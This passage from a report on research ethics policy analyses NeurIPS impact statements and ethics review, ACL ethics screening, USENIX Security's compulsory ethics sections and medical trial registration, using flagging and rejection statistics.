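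Thomson and colleagues also show why self-reports need checking. Of the respondents who had tested a system with human judges in the past five years, 60% said they ran such tests whenever they reported automatic scores. In a systematic review they cite, only 21 of 115 papers with an evaluation included human judges. The respondents and the papers are different samples, but the gap is large. Researchers may well overstate how much they think about harm too, especially because nobody can check what they thought about.

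### The form comes after the work

Authors fill in a submission checklist when the project is nearly finished and only the wording is easy to change. One researcher interviewed by Do and colleagues said that ethics statements make people think about society "when they are writing" and not when they are designing a study. Users of NeurIPS's checklist assistant most often planned to improve the justifications on the form.

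A checklist submitted with the paper could still affect earlier work, because authors know next year's questions in advance. Researchers who use the checklist throughout a project, as ACL recommends, will have completed it by the time they submit. Magnusson and colleagues argue that checklists may matter most as guides for newcomers writing their first papers, even if nobody enforces them. Thomson and colleagues' figures fit this idea. About 86% of PhD students and recent graduates said they always or frequently share their code, compared with 69% of people who had held a doctorate for ten years or more. But the gap could also arise because students write more of the code themselves and have less reason to protect it, and the more senior group had only 36 people.

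Planning ahead probably works better for some questions than for others. A team that expects a question about consent or computing hardware can collect signed forms or log the hardware it uses. It has nothing so definite to prepare for a question about "negative societal impacts". The researchers Do and colleagues interviewed knew that grant bodies and conferences would ask about impacts, but none of them considered impacts in advance. Rules that change every year also make planning harder.

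Researchers can be asked earlier, as Stanford has done by reviewing projects before it releases funding, but they may still not take the question seriously. Prunkl and colleagues point out that the UK's research funder dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. Advice that researchers have to seek out may not reach them either. Some junior researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues wanted to consult an ethics committee about their ideas, but two senior interviewees said such a service had already closed, partly because few people used it.

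### Candour may cost acceptance

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) developed exercises to help researchers discuss the limitations of their work, and tested them with 30 people. More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One disclosed only a few, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Two had advisers who told them they listed too many.

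Most of these limitations were technical, such as a method that works only on certain data. But one researcher knew of limitations that could harm society and left them out "because societal impacts aren't mentioned in other ML research papers". A compulsory statement can help with this worry about breaking with custom, because a paper that discusses harm doesn't look unusual when every paper has to do so.

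NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward candour, but it is unclear how many authors believe that reviewers do. A reviewer may lower a paper's score because of a weakness the authors admitted, without mentioning the admission, and the authors would never know. Smith and colleagues recorded what people feared but did not measure whether candid papers do worse.

The fear is also hard to reconcile with Abuhamad and Rheault's finding that most submitters thought the statements had counted for nothing. If the submitters were right, an honest paragraph about misuse carried no risk but also brought no benefit, so an author short of time before the deadline would do better to work on the experiments. Indifference may therefore be a bigger obstacle to good impact statements than fear. Prunkl and colleagues suggested a prize for good statements, which would at least give authors a reason to try.

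### Few authors know how to foresee harm

Only seven of Hantke and colleagues' 20 interviewees had received any training in ethics, and two of those seven were junior. In Do and colleagues' study, a new faculty member felt responsible for the consequences of the work but "incredibly ill-equipped" to do anything useful about them. Professors in that study assumed that students learned about ethics in their courses, while students assumed that their advisers would spot any problem.

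Smith and colleagues found that junior researchers had more trouble recognising limitations than senior ones, partly because so few papers discuss them. But two people with more than five years in the field, who said they had no difficulty, defined limitations narrowly, as only a lack of "generalizability" or "robustness".

Training and better materials should help. One professor told Do and colleagues about a student who had taken an ethics class and noticed serious issues the professor had overlooked in a project. Researchers can also learn from specialists' feedback. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues report that some authors made significant improvements after reading ethics reviewers' comments, though authors replied to only 31% of those reviews. Materials alone may do less. Card decks for brainstorming about the effects of technology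 have existed for years, but none of Do and colleagues' interviewees reported using them. Hantke and colleagues heard from a junior researcher who would not read educational material before writing an ethics section.

Some consequences would surprise even a well-trained author. Do and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The public fed it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the team spent nights fixing it and eventually issued a disclaimer. A longer impact statement would probably not have predicted this response, but a small trial release might have revealed it with less trouble.

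### Responsibility is spread over many people

A harmful product usually depends on the work of many people, including those who invented the method, gathered the data, built the system and decided to use it. Liu and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands" and saw it in impact statements that blamed harm on malicious users or biased data. Do and colleagues heard similar reasoning in interviews. Nearly all their interviewees thought their work was at too early a stage to do much damage, and none could say when they should start looking into possible harms. Some felt that research meant to help society needed less scrutiny. One interviewee had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

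Several interviewees relied on their IRB to catch problems. This is a mistake, because US rules bar IRBs from considering how research affects society at large. Researchers who believe the IRB has considered these effects have one less reason to think about them.

No author controls what others do with a published method. Abuhamad and Rheault wanted funders, institutions and conference organisers to share the task, and Prunkl and colleagues worried that a compulsory statement would wrongly suggest that individual engineers are the best judges of social impact. But Do and colleagues' interviewees had less of an excuse than they thought. They were chosen because their applied research could lead to systems for the general public, and nine of the 20 had already released one. They were also the people best placed to change or stop their own projects. The adviser who turned down a student's idea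 had the authority to do so and a specific proposal to judge, whereas a whole team is responsible for an impact statement about a finished paper, and nobody in particular is in charge of the answer.

### What 18,000 hours would have to buy

NeurIPS received over 9,000 submissions in 2020. If each team spent two hours on its statement, the total was 18,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. This is probably too high for the writing itself, because the vast majority of submitters in Abuhamad and Rheault's study spent less than two hours. At an average of one hour, the total would be 9,000 hours. But these estimates leave out reviewers, who would add 2,250 hours if three people each spent five minutes on every statement. At two hours each, statements for the 17,491 submissions to NeurIPS in 2024 would take about 35,000 hours.

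The requirements take little of a single team's time. A professor in Do and colleagues' study said that AI researchers can go from starting a project to a written paper in three months. That is roughly 500 working hours for one person, so two hours spent on the requirements is less than half a percent of the total. The work is inconvenient mainly because authors do it in the last days before a deadline.

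If an hour of a researcher's time is worth $50, the 18,000 hours cost $900,000, or $100 per submission. The requirement would pay for itself if one paper in a thousand, nine in all, changed in a way that prevented $100,000 of harm each, for example because a team removed private information from a dataset before releasing it. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but the requirement could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on 99.9% of papers.

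The nine changes would have to be ones the teams would not have made anyway, and nobody has documented that many. Reflection could also count as a benefit if it carried over into later projects, as it did for the researcher who wrote an ethics section for USENIX Security. Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees doubted the benefits justified the effort, because so few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

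Organisers could improve the balance by asking for less from authors whose work carries little risk, as ICML does with its ready-made sentence.

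## How ethics review at conferences selects and handles papers

When reviewers raise ethical concerns about a paper, the larger conferences add an ethics review. People chosen for their knowledge of privacy, law or bias read the paper and advise both its authors and the chairs. The chairs can make acceptance depend on that advice, which gives ethics review a power over research that a checklist lacks. But only a few percent of submissions receive an ethics review, and whether a paper does depends heavily on which reviewers it was assigned.

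### From a ticked box to a decision

NeurIPS tried out ethics review in 2020 and expanded it in 2021, when Bengio and colleagues recruited 105 ethics reviewers. The process that year had four steps:

1. A technical reviewer who was worried about a paper ticked a box on the review form and could name the expertise needed, such as privacy or legal compliance. Area chairs could flag papers too.
2. The organisers used an algorithm to match each flagged paper with two ethics reviewers who had that expertise. Each ethics reviewer had four or five papers.
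3. The ethics reviewers wrote their reviews while the authors were answering the technical ones, then joined the discussion with the authors and the rest of the committee.
4. The area chair weighed both kinds of review. In the few serious cases, the ethics chairs and program chairs made the decision.

In the 2020 pilot, the organisers sought ethics reviews only for papers likely to be accepted on technical grounds. The 2021 chairs described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and extended them to every flagged paper so that authors could learn from the comments even if their papers were likely to be rejected.

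The basic process has not changed much since. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers confirm or refute the flagged concern, look for others, and judge whether the authors have done enough to address them. Authors do not have to remove a risk completely. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired the process that year, scheduled ten days for ethics reviews in the main track. NeurIPS (2026) allowed two weeks in July, the first of which overlapped with ICML, and asked each person to review up to five papers. Ethics reviewers only advise, and the program committee makes every decision.

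A technical reviewer can also act on an ethical concern alone. In its 2025 review form, NeurIPS listed "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason for the lowest score. A paper rejected this way does not appear in the ethics review figures, so they may understate how often ethical problems lead to rejection.

Authors' checklists play a small part in ethics review. In 2021, the checklist pointed ethics reviewers to the relevant sections so that they would not need to read the whole paper. Bengio and colleagues found that this was not enough, because ethics reviewers had to read everything to judge whether authors had thought properly about an issue.

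### Which papers reviewers flagged

In 2021, technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 main-track submissions, or 2.9%. Only eight of the flagged papers (3%) had flags from more than one reviewer. This may overstate how much reviewers disagreed, because one flag was enough to start an ethics review, and a reviewer who knew that a colleague had already flagged a paper had no reason to flag it again.

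That year's repeat experiment, which used two independent committees, avoids this problem. Of 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), with a roughly 2% chance of three or more. The flags therefore carried some information. A paper flagged by one committee had roughly a 13% chance of being flagged by the other, about five times the usual rate. But 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by only one committee. If NeurIPS had reviewed those 39 only once, as it does most papers, whether an ethics reviewer saw them would have depended on which committee they were assigned to.

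Some of this inconsistency came from papers that should not have been flagged. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers they simply disliked, for example because the results were badly presented. Others had reported plagiarism, which the form mistakenly listed as an ethical issue even though it was a matter for the program chairs. Reviewers flagged 47 papers for research integrity, the category that included plagiarism, and 34 for discrimination and bias.

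False alarms explain only part of this. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both found nothing wrong about 35% of the time. If 35% of the flags in the repeat experiment were also false, each committee would still have missed about a dozen papers with an issue that the other had noticed. Across the whole conference, that would be around 130 missed papers, compared with about 170 flagged papers in which at least one ethics reviewer would have seen an issue. The estimate is rough because it rests on a few dozen papers, and it leaves out any paper that both committees missed.

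### When two ethics reviewers read the same paper

Of the flagged papers in 2021, 202 received two ethics reviews. The percentages Bengio and colleagues published imply that both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of these papers, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%, compared with the 50% expected if each had decided by coin toss.

Judgments about ethics were not obviously less reliable than judgments about science. The technical committees in the repeat experiment disagreed on nearly as many papers, even though rejecting most papers made it easier for them to agree.

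The ethics reviewers seemed to agree less on whether authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of papers, at least one reviewer said the authors had not, and in 43% of these cases the other said they had. But the question probably confused reviewers. Neither reviewer saw an issue in 35% of papers, so for at least 17% of papers (35% + 82% − 100%), neither saw an issue but at least one still said the authors had failed to acknowledge one. These reviewers may have ticked that box because there was nothing to acknowledge.

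### What became of the flagged papers

NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Authors withdrew 29% of the flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. These differences don't show that a flag lowers a paper's chance of acceptance, since reviewers had used some flags to complain about weak work.

Most issues that ethics reviewers raised were not serious enough to prevent publication. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition of specific mitigations, and eventually accepted all eight in full. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. A paper in the new Datasets and Benchmarks track was also rejected, partly for ethical reasons. The organisers had at first left this track out of the ethics review process,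 and reviewers flagged ten of its papers.

The nine main-track papers with a condition or a rejection amount to one submission in a thousand, but roughly one in five of the flagged papers that were accepted (about 42, or 16% of 265) had to meet a condition. Liu and colleagues note that only these conditional papers were checked before acceptance to verify that authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations. NeurIPS accepted the other 34 or so without that check, relying on the authors to follow the recommendations.

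### What ethics reviewers asked authors to do

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers, including every accepted paper with an ethics review. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were private, so some of the worst cases are probably missing.

| Recommendation | Number of reviews | Share of the 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Add material to the paper | 64 | 67% |
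| Remove material from the paper | 6 | 6% |
| Identify, specify or discuss an issue | 49 | 51% |
| Take a step towards mitigating harm | 26 | 27% |

The categories overlap, but most ethics reviewers clearly asked for more text. Sometimes they wanted facts about how the team had treated its subjects. In one paper that used data from monkeys, the authors had written only that the experiments followed a protocol approved by local authorities, and had answered N/A to the checklist question on review boards. The ethics reviewer asked for details. More often, ethics reviewers asked for discussion. One raised two concerns and told the authors that they "do not have to 'fix' them", only to explain how the concerns affected the value of their model.

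Authors could usually satisfy even a recommendation to mitigate harm by adding a paragraph to their paper. An ethics reviewer of a paper demonstrating a privacy attack wrote that the authors should ideally have a defence ready, but that a fuller discussion of possible defences would be acceptable. Other reviewers asked for more work, such as having a team that reconstructed faces report how well its method performed on different kinds of people, as well as on the whole dataset.

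Ethics reviewers came closest to changing the research when they recommended removing something. One advised a team to drop or replace its experiments on predicting whether a face is attractive. Another objected to the use of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures that its creators had withdrawn because some of the labels were offensive. The researchers agreed to switch datasets, which would mean rerunning experiments. They said they had used the collection "simply because" an earlier conference paper had. A single comment was enough to change their minds, apparently because they had never decided that the benefits of using it outweighed the harm.

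Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. They also defended their work, pointing to its benefits in 15 replies and narrowing its intended use in 12. One team wrote that it did not want anyone to put its model into production. Liu and colleagues recorded what authors promised, but not what appeared in the final papers. Nishi and colleagues found few changes to methods in resubmitted papers, so promises to add text are probably easier to keep than promises to change methods.

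Authors whose reviews stayed private replied less often, at a rate of about 24%, inferred from the overall rate of 31% that Bengio and colleagues report. Authors could already see their technical scores when the ethics reviews arrived, so those who expected a rejection had little reason to argue about ethics. They may still have learned something from the reviews, but the low reply rate is discouraging because the chairs had extended the process to such papers to educate their authors.

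In 14 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewer said the issue affected a whole area of research. Some used this to excuse the paper. One wrote that nobody should hold a single team responsible for using JFT-300M, a large private image dataset, because it was already well established. But when another paper's authors admitted that their method needed a great deal of data and added that every rival method did too, the ethics reviewer called the admission a good first step that left the main concern unanswered.

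The process may also have influenced research outside the conference. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford launched ethics reviews of their own projects and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, the process may have changed conduct most in projects that conference reviewers had not yet seen.

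### Withdrawn datasets and keyword searches

Late in the 2021 review period, the NeurIPS program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for terms related to surveillance and to generating faces and voices. They found papers that should have had an ethics review but that no reviewer had flagged, though Bengio and colleagues do not say how many. The withdrawn datasets that kept appearing in papers at the conference included Tiny Images, Duke MTMC (camera footage of people on a university campus) and a large set of celebrity faces. The chairs searched again in 2022, for terms such as "facial recognition", and Luccioni and colleagues report that they again found clear issues that the technical reviewers had missed.

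A reviewer who knows nothing about ethics could still use a list to spot a withdrawn dataset by name. NeurIPS published such a list in 2022, and its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) named a version of the Duke dataset as one that authors should not use. The Code of Ethics that NeurIPS applied in 2026 tells authors to confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available, and rules out withdrawn data except for audits and critical assessment.

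This rule is more likely to change what researchers do than most of what conferences ask about harm, because it is specific, authors can learn of it before they start their experiments, and they can usually comply by choosing other data. It would also be easy to test by counting how many NeurIPS papers used the listed datasets before and after 2022, and comparing the trend with the one at a conference without a list.

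Keyword searches apply the same test to every submission, so whether a paper is flagged depends less on which reviewers it gets. But a search for a dataset's name doesn't distinguish papers that trained a model on the dataset from papers that criticised it. It also misses data that appears under another name. CIFAR-10, one of the field's most common test sets, contains pictures taken from Tiny Images, but a search for CIFAR-10 would return far more papers than ethics reviewers could read. Researchers may also describe surveillance work in neutral terms, such as matching a person across several cameras.

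Bengio and colleagues recommended that future organisers search early and send the results to ethics review automatically. A language model could now do this and take more account of context. The NeurIPS checklist assistant scored answers about the Code of Ethics erratically, so organisers would do better to ask a language model narrow questions, such as which datasets the team used and for what.

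### Do fewer flags mean more ethical research?

In the 2023 report on ethics review at NeurIPS, the chairs said that reviewers had flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% the year before. They were particularly pleased by the fall in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, and believed the trend meant that "the ethics of ML research is being taken more seriously".

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
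|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022, as counted by Luccioni and colleagues | 10,858 | 500 | 4.6% | 128 (main track) |
| 2022, as counted by the 2023 chairs | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | No figure |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 (main-track submissions) | 21,575 | No figure | No figure | 641 |

Two counts of the papers flagged in 2022 differ. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, while the 2023 chairs gave 362 and 112. The later main-track count is lower, so papers found late cannot account for the whole difference. The 2023 chairs labelled their statistics preliminary and did not explain the change.

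In the main track, the share of flagged papers fell only from 3.48% to 3.20% by the 2023 chairs' own count, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The form also changed between the two years. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, so the chairs had to read 115 such papers, and they found no apparent issue in 103. In 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern, which probably prevented many careless flags. Without those 103 papers, Luccioni and colleagues' count for 2022 drops to 316, or 3.0% of main-track submissions. By this measure the rate rose slightly in 2023.

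The fall in the datasets track is harder to dismiss. The share of flagged papers fell from 25% to 11% by the 2023 chairs' count, or from 18% to 11% if Luccioni and colleagues were right about 2022. Authors may have become more careful about consent and documentation. But submissions to the track had more than doubled, and a smaller share of the new ones may have been datasets about people. Flags were also a poor guide to real problems. In 2022 the chairs confirmed an ethical issue in only 31 of the 81 flagged papers. They considered two of these issues minor, 25 serious, and four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. A count of confirmed issues in 2023 would test the chairs' belief much better, but they did not publish one.

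Main-track flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023. The chairs described this as nearly triple the rate, but they seem to have divided the 2023 figure by the previous year's total. The correct share is 31% of flagged papers, up from 13% in 2022. Part of the increase must come from the new form, since a third of the 2022 flags had no area or were marked "I don't know".

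The 2024 figures make it very hard to defend the chairs' reading of the lower 2023 rate as a sign of more ethical research. NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flagged papers, or 5.48% of submissions, the highest rate so far. By the same reasoning, researchers must have become much less ethical within a year. The rate more likely depends on the form, the guidance, the popular topics and the people reviewing. More flags could even be a good sign, if reviewers had become better at noticing problems.

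So many flags also strain the capacity of ethics reviewers. The 377 reviewers would have had to take just over five papers each to give all 958 papers two ethics reviews, which is more than the limit. NeurIPS (2025) had 641 ethics reviewers the following year, but did not report in its fact sheet how many papers they handled. Flagging is unlikely to have become more consistent. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs wrote that growth had made reviewing noisier and raised the chance that inexperienced people would handle a paper.

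Outsiders also have less information than they did in 2021. NeurIPS now lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers, although it publishes the technical reviews automatically. This protects authors from public attacks over concerns that may be unfounded, but anyone repeating Liu and colleagues' study could read only the ethics reviews that authors chose to publish.

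### How the ACL conferences do it

The ACL has a standing ethics committee that, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026), sets guidelines and coordinates with the ethics chairs of individual conferences. These chairs screen the flags before assigning anyone to review a paper, which is the main difference from NeurIPS in 2021. According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, about 4% of submissions get a full ethics review.

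Flags need screening because, according to ACL, a "huge majority" come with no justification, or with one such as "None". Reviewers also flag papers for lacking an ethics section or for an incomplete checklist. ACL tells them that neither is enough for a full ethics review, so a careless checklist answer won't normally send a paper to an ethics reviewer. The committee declines to offer a checklist for ethical concerns, "which would give the false impression that everything is in it", even though authors have to complete the Responsible NLP Checklist when they submit.

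ACL is also stricter than NeurIPS about what counts as an ethical issue. Its ethics reviewers must tie each complaint to the code of ethics and suggest a remedy, and they must not apply their own country's laws to everyone. The guidance includes an invented review of a system that identifies people as gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code, a commitment about conduct that extra text in the paper could not replace.

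ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* gives figures for two early rounds, which can be compared with those from the NeurIPS main track.

| Conference | Flagged | Received ethics review | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |

At NAACL, 17% of the papers that had an ethics review were given conditions or rejected on ethical grounds, compared with under 4% at NeurIPS. EMNLP's figure of 14 out of 15 is a special case because the organisers called in the ethics chairs only after ordinary reviewing was over, presumably for the papers that worried them most. Conferences may also count differently, since ACL's records can include papers rejected for both scientific and ethical reasons.

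ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) gives the fullest account of outcomes. Reviewers flagged 391 papers for the 2024 conference, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review. About 20 papers were withdrawn or desk-rejected. The chairs list decisions on 56: one had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and for four they recommended rejection. Screening had removed nearly all the false alarms. However, an ethics chair took part in each decision and may have been inclined to find an issue in a paper the chairs had already selected.

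ACL authors receive their reviews before choosing whether to commit a paper to a conference. They committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethics issues, but only seven of the 26 with serious issues (the count in this part of the chairs' report). Some authors may have held a paper back to fix the problem, which would be an effect of ethics review on research. Others may have had poor technical scores or taken the paper to a conference with a less demanding ethics review. Tracking where the 19 uncommitted papers with serious issues next appeared would show which explanation applies.

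The program chairs accepted three of the seven papers with serious issues, relying on the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations. They also checked that accepted papers had addressed the ethics reviews, for instance in the discussion. Review schedules leave little time for larger changes, such as collecting new data or obtaining consent again. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for 2025 sets targets of screening flagged papers within 48 hours, finding two ethics reviewers for each where possible, and giving the program chairs at least 48 hours with the recommendations before authors learn the result.

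## Penalties for authors who do not comply

A conference can punish authors for leaving out a form, for filling it in falsely, or for how they did the research. Leaving out the form is the easiest offence to prove and to avoid, so a penalty for it gets forms completed but may not change anything else. The most informative cases come from outside AI. A leading security conference rejected hundreds of papers in one year for breaking its submission rules, many of them because they lacked an ethics section. Medical journals changed what researchers did before enrolling patients by threatening to reject their papers.

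### Missing forms, false answers and misconduct

NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper without a checklist, and ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically leave out section numbers and explanations. Organisers can apply both rules by looking only at the checklist. ACL Rolling Review gives authors 48 hours after the deadline to finish the checklist, but they can't change the paper by then. An author who first reads the question on risks during those two days can still answer it honestly but can no longer add a discussion of risks to the paper.

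False answers can also lead to rejection. In June 2025 ACL Rolling Review warned authors that completing the checklist "incorrectly or misleadingly can result in desk rejection". The editors evidently do not apply this to every error, since EMNLP later published 281 main-track papers with contradictory checklists, by Jinnath and Zhao's count, and the contradictions were visible on the forms. The editors may have rejected papers with worse errors, which would not appear in the proceedings.

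Strict enforcement would be hard to defend. When Liu and Shah compared 15 NeurIPS papers with their checklists, they found 16 wrong Yes answers. A conference that rejected every paper with a wrong answer could lose a large part of its programme, mostly over misunderstandings. To punish only dishonest authors, someone would have to compare each answer with the paper and judge whether any wrong answer was deliberate. ACL Rolling Review's current form lets authors skip the parts that do not apply to them, which should prevent some contradictions without punishing anyone.

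The NeurIPS chairs can reject a paper that violates the Code of Ethics, though they seldom do. They threaten much harsher penalties for collusion, in which authors and reviewers secretly arrange favourable reviews. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) lets the chairs reject all of a colluder's papers, give the colluder's name to other conferences and inform the colluder's institution. Hecht and colleagues had wanted employers to hold harmful projects against researchers, whereas NeurIPS is prepared to report researchers to their employers for cheating in peer review.

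Neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review seems to have published how many papers it rejects because of the checklist. The best figures come from computer security.

### Ethics in security papers before the rule

Security researchers look for ways into other people's systems and study leaked passwords, so they had reasons to discuss ethics long before a conference required it. To see how many did, Hantke and colleagues searched the papers published at the field's four leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. They took search terms, such as "review board", from sections with a form of the word "ethics" in the heading, and counted every paper that used at least one term.

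Such terms were largely absent until the late 2000s. By 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers, from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The conferences began to mention ethics in their calls for papers in 2013, when USENIX Security included a single sentence on it. Starting in 2022, three of the four conferences set up ethics committees.

Hantke and colleagues use the count only as background, for good reasons. A paper with one mention of a review board counts the same as one with a page of analysis. The rise may also reflect the growth of subfields such as human-centred security, where researchers were already used to writing about ethics, rather than a change of habits in the rest of the field. And because conferences copy one another's policies and authors take time to respond to them, nobody can trace the rise to a particular policy. But the count does show that voluntary reporting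 was still limited, since more than 70% of the papers at USENIX Security in 2024 contained none of the terms.

### USENIX Security 2025

USENIX Security, which also publishes research on the security of AI models, required an ethics section in every paper submitted to its 2025 conference. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), authors had to argue that their research and its publication were ethical. They also had to be ready to confirm on the submission site that the team had considered ethics and that the paper had a clearly marked section on it. They got one extra page for the ethics section and a statement about sharing their code and data.

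The organisers hoped to influence the research as well as the paper. They told authors that sometimes "the right ethical decision is not to do a project" and urged them to read the ethics guidelines before starting, though they accepted that some projects were already under way.

The conference took submissions in two rounds. Hantke and colleagues report that the chairs rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, primarily because the ethics section was missing, and that the rule caught many authors off guard. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the chairs' totals for the year. The chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) without full review for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. These totals also include other breaches, such as formatting errors.

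The two sources together also give a rough rejection rate for the second round. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first round, that round had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second round must then have had more than 1,160, so the chairs rejected at most about 9% of them. The rate fell by more than half within five months.

Even a 9% desk-rejection rate would be high for this field. At one deadline for its 2019 conference, USENIX Security desk-rejected 4 of 260 submissions (1.5%). NDSS (2025), another of the four leading conferences, had no compulsory ethics section and desk-rejected 9 of 374 papers in its summer round and 49 of 995 in the autumn, about 4% overall. If USENIX Security would otherwise have desk-rejected 5% of its first-round papers, about 185 teams missed out on a review because of the new rules. Some of their papers may have lacked only the statement on code and data,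 which was also new that year.

Many of these authors had presumably confirmed on the submission site that their paper had an ethics section. They were probably careless rather than dishonest, since an author gains nothing by claiming to have a section that anyone can see is missing. This suggests that people pay little attention to a box they must tick to submit.

The rule got authors to write about ethics. Only 28.3% of the previous year's papers had used any ethics term, while nearly 80% of submissions under the rule passed the chairs' first check. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers only accepted papers and depends on a keyword search. Still, the difference is far larger than the voluntary trend could have produced in a year.

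### How researchers reacted, and what USENIX did next

One former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections, but others said authors are responsible for reading the call for papers. Six of the 20 interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or analysing code on a researcher's own machine, did not need an in-depth discussion of ethics. The organisers disagreed because they run an applied conference and expected ethics to matter for every submission.

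The best argument for requiring the section from everyone came from an interviewee who said that the worst ethical problems arise in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". An optional section does little for those authors, since they will conclude they do not need one.

USENIX changed the rule three times in the next two years.

| Deadline | Ethics discussion | If authors left it out |
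|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Compulsory, in the body of the paper or on the extra page | Desk rejection |
| January 2025 | Compulsory, under the title "Ethics considerations", just before the references | Desk rejection |
| August 2025 and February 2026 | Compulsory, in an appendix called "Ethical Considerations" | Desk rejection, also possible for an inadequate or misnamed appendix |
| August 2026 and January 2027 | Recommended, in an appendix | Reviewers may ask for more information |

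USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) changed the required title of the ethics section from "Ethics considerations" to "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs could desk-reject a paper for using the wrong one. An author who reused the previous year's heading therefore risked rejection for a reason unrelated to ethics. USENIX probably fixed the section's title and position for the second round so that the chairs could find it quickly. The 2025 rules also called for more thought, in the form of a stakeholder analysis, which means working out whom the research and its publication could affect and how.

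USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) no longer requires the appendix for the 2027 conference. The organisers now expect most papers to need only limited ethical analysis, and want authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. They no longer penalise authors for omitting the appendix, but can still reject a paper if they object to the research itself on ethical grounds.

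Hantke and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They would keep the section compulsory but let authors exempt themselves after answering four questions: who has a stake in the research, how it might affect them, what the team did to limit harm, and why it went ahead. They argue that every team would then have to consider ethics at least briefly. The questions would also make the section much like a checklist, and several of their interviewees suggested copying the NeurIPS checklist to reduce rejections on formal grounds. The 2026 ACM CCS template includes an ethics section that follows that year's USENIX policy, so the policy was spreading while USENIX was giving it up.

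The 2027 papers will provide a better test of habit than NeurIPS did in 2021, because security authors can still put ethics in an appendix that takes no space from the main text. The section is now only recommended, after four compulsory rounds. If most papers keep it, the rule will have created a habit, but if the share falls back towards 28%, the rule will have produced text only while authors faced a penalty.

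### How medical journals got trials registered

Medical journals faced a more serious form of selective reporting. Companies and academics could publish the trials that favoured a drug and leave the others unpublished, or change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would publish a clinical trial only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, while trials already under way had until 13 September to be registered.

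Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main American registry around the deadline. The number rose 73% in about five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The study had no comparison group, and many of the new entries were older trials registered late. But it is very unlikely that so many investigators registered at that moment for some other reason.

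This penalty changed what researchers did because they had to register a new trial before enrolling patients and could not make up for a missed registration later. An AI researcher, by contrast, can write an impact statement the night before the deadline. Trial investigators had to think about publication before the trial began, and they left a dated public record of what they planned to measure. The leading journals also acted together, so an author could not take an unregistered trial to an equally prestigious journal. Conferences on AI and security set their rules separately. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen a paper appear at one leading security conference after another had rejected it on ethical grounds.

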